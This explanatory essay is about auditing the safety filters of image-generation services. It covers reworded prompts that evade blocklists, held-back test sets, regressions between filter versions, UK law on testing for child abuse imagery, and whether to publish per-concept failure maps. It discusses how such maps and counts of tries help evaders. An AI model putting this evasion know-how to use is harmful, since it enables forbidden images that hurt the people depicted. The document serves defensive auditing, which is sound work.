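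If the 32 reworded cigarette requests that the filter misses each day use 30 different wordings, adding a single word to the blocklist won't help much. The provider can instead retrain a detector on examples of the concept and, for the harmless class, neutral sentences about the same scenes. Retraining takes longer than adding a word and also changes the results for other concepts.

It is better to repair the output filter when the finished picture plainly shows the concept. If the filter now catches 60% of the cigarette pictures that reach it, raising that to 80% would halve the misses, from 50 to 25, whatever words the users chose. The provider would still pay to generate the pictures that the filter blocks.

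Putting "car" or "wine" on a word list to catch drink-driving would block thousands of innocent requests. The provider needs a filter that checks for the two together, such as a language model with a sentence about drink-driving added to its policy. The same kind of filter could apply the medical exception for wounds. Raising the detector's threshold for wounds would be simpler, but it would also let through more forbidden images.

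### Retesting on wordings held back from the repair

Developers who see the prompts a filter failed on can fix the filter for those prompts without improving it much otherwise. To detect this, the auditor splits the reworded prompts in half before anyone starts work, gives one half to the developers and keeps the other for testing. Near-copies have to go in the same half, or the developers will in effect have seen some of the test prompts.

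Suppose the developers receive 50 of the 100 dogfighting rewordings and add every unlisted name they find to the blocklist. The block rate, initially 16% on both halves, rises to 90% on the developers' 50 prompts and to 36% on the 50 that the auditor kept.

If the auditor drew both halves from the same source, the second figure, 36%, is the one to expect from new requests. At that rate, overall coverage would be 84%, with 32 misses a day, whereas the first figure would have implied 95% and about 10. The 36% is a rough estimate, since 18 blocks in 50 give an interval of 24% to 50%.

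Held-back prompts become less reliable as a test when developers reuse them to choose between repairs. If the developers try ten equally good versions of a repair and keep the one that scores best on the 50 held-back prompts, that score will be up to 10 percentage points too high by luck. The auditor can avoid this by using the held-back prompts once, on the final version only, and writing new prompts for the next repair. The harmless requests should also be held back and replaced in this way, because developers can tune the filter to allow a particular set of first-aid posters.

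### Catching regressions between versions

Fixing how the filter handles one concept can make it worse on another, so the auditor has to rerun the whole map. Sending the same prompts to the old and new versions on the same days makes the comparison more precise. In the next table, each version receives 100 forbidden requests per concept, with wordings in the same proportions that users write them.

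| Concept | Old version, blocked | New version, blocked | Old version, missed a day | New version, missed a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cigarettes | 95 | 96 | 50 | 40 |
| Drink-driving | 25 | 60 | 30 | 16 |
| Dogfighting | 80 | 84 | 40 | 32 |
| Wounds | 98 | 85 | 6 | 45 |
| Total | 298 of 400 | 325 of 400 | 126 | 133 |

The new version blocks a clearly larger share of the test prompts, but it lets slightly more forbidden pictures reach users, because it improved mostly on a concept that few people request. An average over concepts should therefore be weighted by real traffic, at least when the provider wants to know what users will receive.

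The regression is in the wounds row. The new version passed 14 prompts that the old one had blocked and blocked one that the old one had passed. Chance alone would produce a split that lopsided in about one of every 1,000 comparisons, so the change is real unless the auditor picked this row out of a very long table.

In this example the provider had raised the threshold for wounds to stop the filter blocking first-aid posters. Mistaken blocks fell from 200 to 50 a day, but the filter also let through 39 more forbidden pictures. Some providers would accept that trade-off, but someone should make the decision knowing both effects.

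New versions can arrive within weeks, too quickly to build a full map for each one. A provider can instead test every release with a small fixed set of prompts, including those that exposed earlier failures and some harmless controls, and save the full map for larger changes. The fixed set only detects old faults that return, so finding new ones requires new prompts.

### Concepts that nobody may lawfully test

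Some rows have to stay empty. Under UK law, making a sexual image of a child is a crime even for someone testing a filter, and a test that found a gap would produce such an image. The map should mark this concept "not tested". Predicting its rate from similar concepts would be misleading, because providers often use special tools to block it, and the rates for other sexual content are poor evidence of how well those tools work.

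Researchers can sometimes use a stand-in, a lawful concept that resembles the forbidden one in the relevant respect. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach to evaluate concept filtering, a defence applied before the model is trained. The developer removes pictures of children from the training data, in the hope that the model will then be unable to combine children with sexual content it has learned from pictures of adults. Removing only the illegal pictures is not enough, because image models can combine concepts they have encountered separately.

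The stand-in was a child wearing glasses. It combines the filtered concept with an ordinary one, and researchers can legally generate it and show it to the people who judge the results.

The study first compared more than 20 automatic ways of finding children in two sets of captioned pictures. The best method found 94% of the pictures that showed children. If 5% of a billion training pictures showed children, a developer who used that method would leave 3 million of them in the training data.

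The researchers then trained models on filtered and unfiltered data and had people judge the pictures. Filtering made the stand-in harder to generate, and the children who did appear looked older, but a user still needed at most 12 prompts to produce the stand-in with high probability. The filtered models also had more trouble with harmless requests for playgrounds and young women. Creţu and colleagues conclude that current filtering gives limited protection to models whose files stay private and none to open-weight models, because people who have the files can restore what the filtering removed.

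Creţu and colleagues measure protection by the number of tries a user needs, which suits serious content better than a blocking rate does. If a filter stops 99% of tries, a user has a 95% chance of success within 299 independent tries, which take 50 minutes at ten seconds each. They give 20 years as an example of a sufficiently long search. At the same speed, that is about 63 million tries, and by the rule of three an auditor would need roughly as many test requests, all blocked, to confirm that the filter protects this well. So although sampling can expose inadequate protection against a determined user, it can hardly ever confirm that protection is adequate. For serious content, banning repeat offenders and limiting the number of tries therefore matter more than another decimal place in the blocking rate.

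The figure of 12 prompts does not apply to a hosted service. The experiments measured what a model could draw after its training data had changed, whereas a service's request filter is supposed to allow a child in glasses. A provider could adapt the idea by forbidding a harmless combination, such as a cyclist in a red hat, on a private copy of its service. Its staff would enforce the rule in the usual way, and the provider would then measure the rewording gap. This would test how well the provider turns a rule into a working filter. It would not test detectors trained on illegal material, or show how well a filter holds up against people who have spent months looking for ways around it.

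### What UK law allows

The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) acknowledged that companies could not legally test, or at least faced serious legal risk if they tested, whether an AI system could produce child abuse images, extreme pornography or intimate images made without consent. As a result, developers could not tell when their safeguards had failed. Most relied on "indirect and imperfect methods", according to *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI).

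Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force since 29 June 2026, allows the Secretary of State to make regulations that give authorised testers a defence against prosecution. The Act does not itself permit any test. Parliament must first approve the regulations in draft, and a tester must also be authorised. No regulations under section 111 had been found by early December 2026, and until some exist, an auditor should assume that the old prohibition applies in full.

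The future defence can cover testing whether a technology was made or adapted to create prohibited material, and whether people could use it for that purpose. The listed offences cover extreme pornography and fake intimate images of adults as well as images of children. The regulations may set conditions and fees, and may make breaching the conditions a crime punishable by a fine.

AISI expects the government to authorise only a few organisations, such as AI developers and charities. It is helping the Home Office design safeguards against leaks and protections for the researchers' wellbeing. Most independent auditors will probably have to keep using stand-ins.

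The act also creates a new offence that affects auditors who study open-weight models. Section 72 makes it a crime in England and Wales to make, possess or supply an image generator made or adapted to create child abuse images, and the next two sections do the same for Northern Ireland and Scotland. The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet (2026) explains that the offence targets offenders who optimise models for this purpose, not AI developers. The offence was not yet in force in August 2026. Once it is, an auditor who knowingly downloads such a model to examine it, without an authorisation, could be committing a crime.

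AISI points out that tests before release cannot prevent people from misusing a model afterwards. AISI and Thorn, a child-safety organisation, have published a protocol that also covers the websites that host models, and suggests monitoring and access controls. AISI encourages companies to adopt the protocol but cannot require them to. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that an MP asked the government in January 2026 about making the protocol mandatory, and that the minister only referred to an earlier answer.

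### Who should see the map

Rando and colleagues, who uncovered the hidden list in Stable Diffusion's safety checker, wanted providers to publish their filters' known failures. Providers can reply that people could use a table of forbidden concepts with low blocking rates to choose which requests to try.

How much a published map helps someone evade the filter depends on what they want. Someone who wants a picture of a dogfight from a service that passes 84% of reworded requests will usually succeed on the first or second attempt, so the published rate saves them almost no effort. Someone who would accept any of 500 hateful symbols, only one of which gets past the filter, would need about 250 tries on average to find it, and the map would reduce that to one. A collection of the prompts that passed would help both people, so an auditor should not publish one until the gaps are closed.

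Publishing every row lets outsiders notice concepts the provider never thought of, check the auditor's sampling and compare services. Medical illustrators could see that the filter blocks 40% of harmless requests about wounds and stop blaming their own prompts. Publication also pressures the provider to fix the filter.

Keeping the map secret protects less than it seems to, because a determined group can build its own for less than $3,000, at the prices in Yang and colleagues' test of image editing. But the group would have to send tens of thousands of suspicious requests without losing its accounts, and publishing the map would remove that risk.

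Category-level figures, like those in OpenAI's system cards, are much less useful to evaders, but they can also hide the failures that an audit is meant to find. If a category has 50 concepts, and the filter blocks 49 of them 96% of the time and the last one 5% of the time, the average is 94%, and readers would assume the filter is uniformly good. A provider could correct this impression without naming the concept by also publishing the number of concepts below target and the lowest rate in each category. Such figures should also cover harmless requests.

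Under confidential access, auditors and regulators receive the full map and the prompts, while the public gets a summary. Someone independent can then find the concept at 5% without advertising it. But a provider may refuse access or choose an auditor who is unlikely to cause trouble, and the public cannot check the conclusions. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by British MPs on advanced AI in general, lists the lack of statutory powers to access models and the lack of independent verification of safety claims among the gaps in UK regulation. Without such powers, a regulator gets confidential access only if the company agrees.

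A provider can publish all of the map's block rates for harmless requests, since they reveal little of use to an evader and over-blocking is the error that is hardest to notice when the rates are secret. For forbidden requests, it could publish the figures for each category, including the number of failing concepts, and show the individual rows only to auditors. It could release a row once the repair for that concept has passed a test on held-back wordings, except for the most serious content, because a later version might reopen the gap.

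The auditor, too, has reason to keep some of the test prompts confidential. If the provider receives all of them, its developers can train the filter on them, and the next audit will mostly measure how well that training worked.
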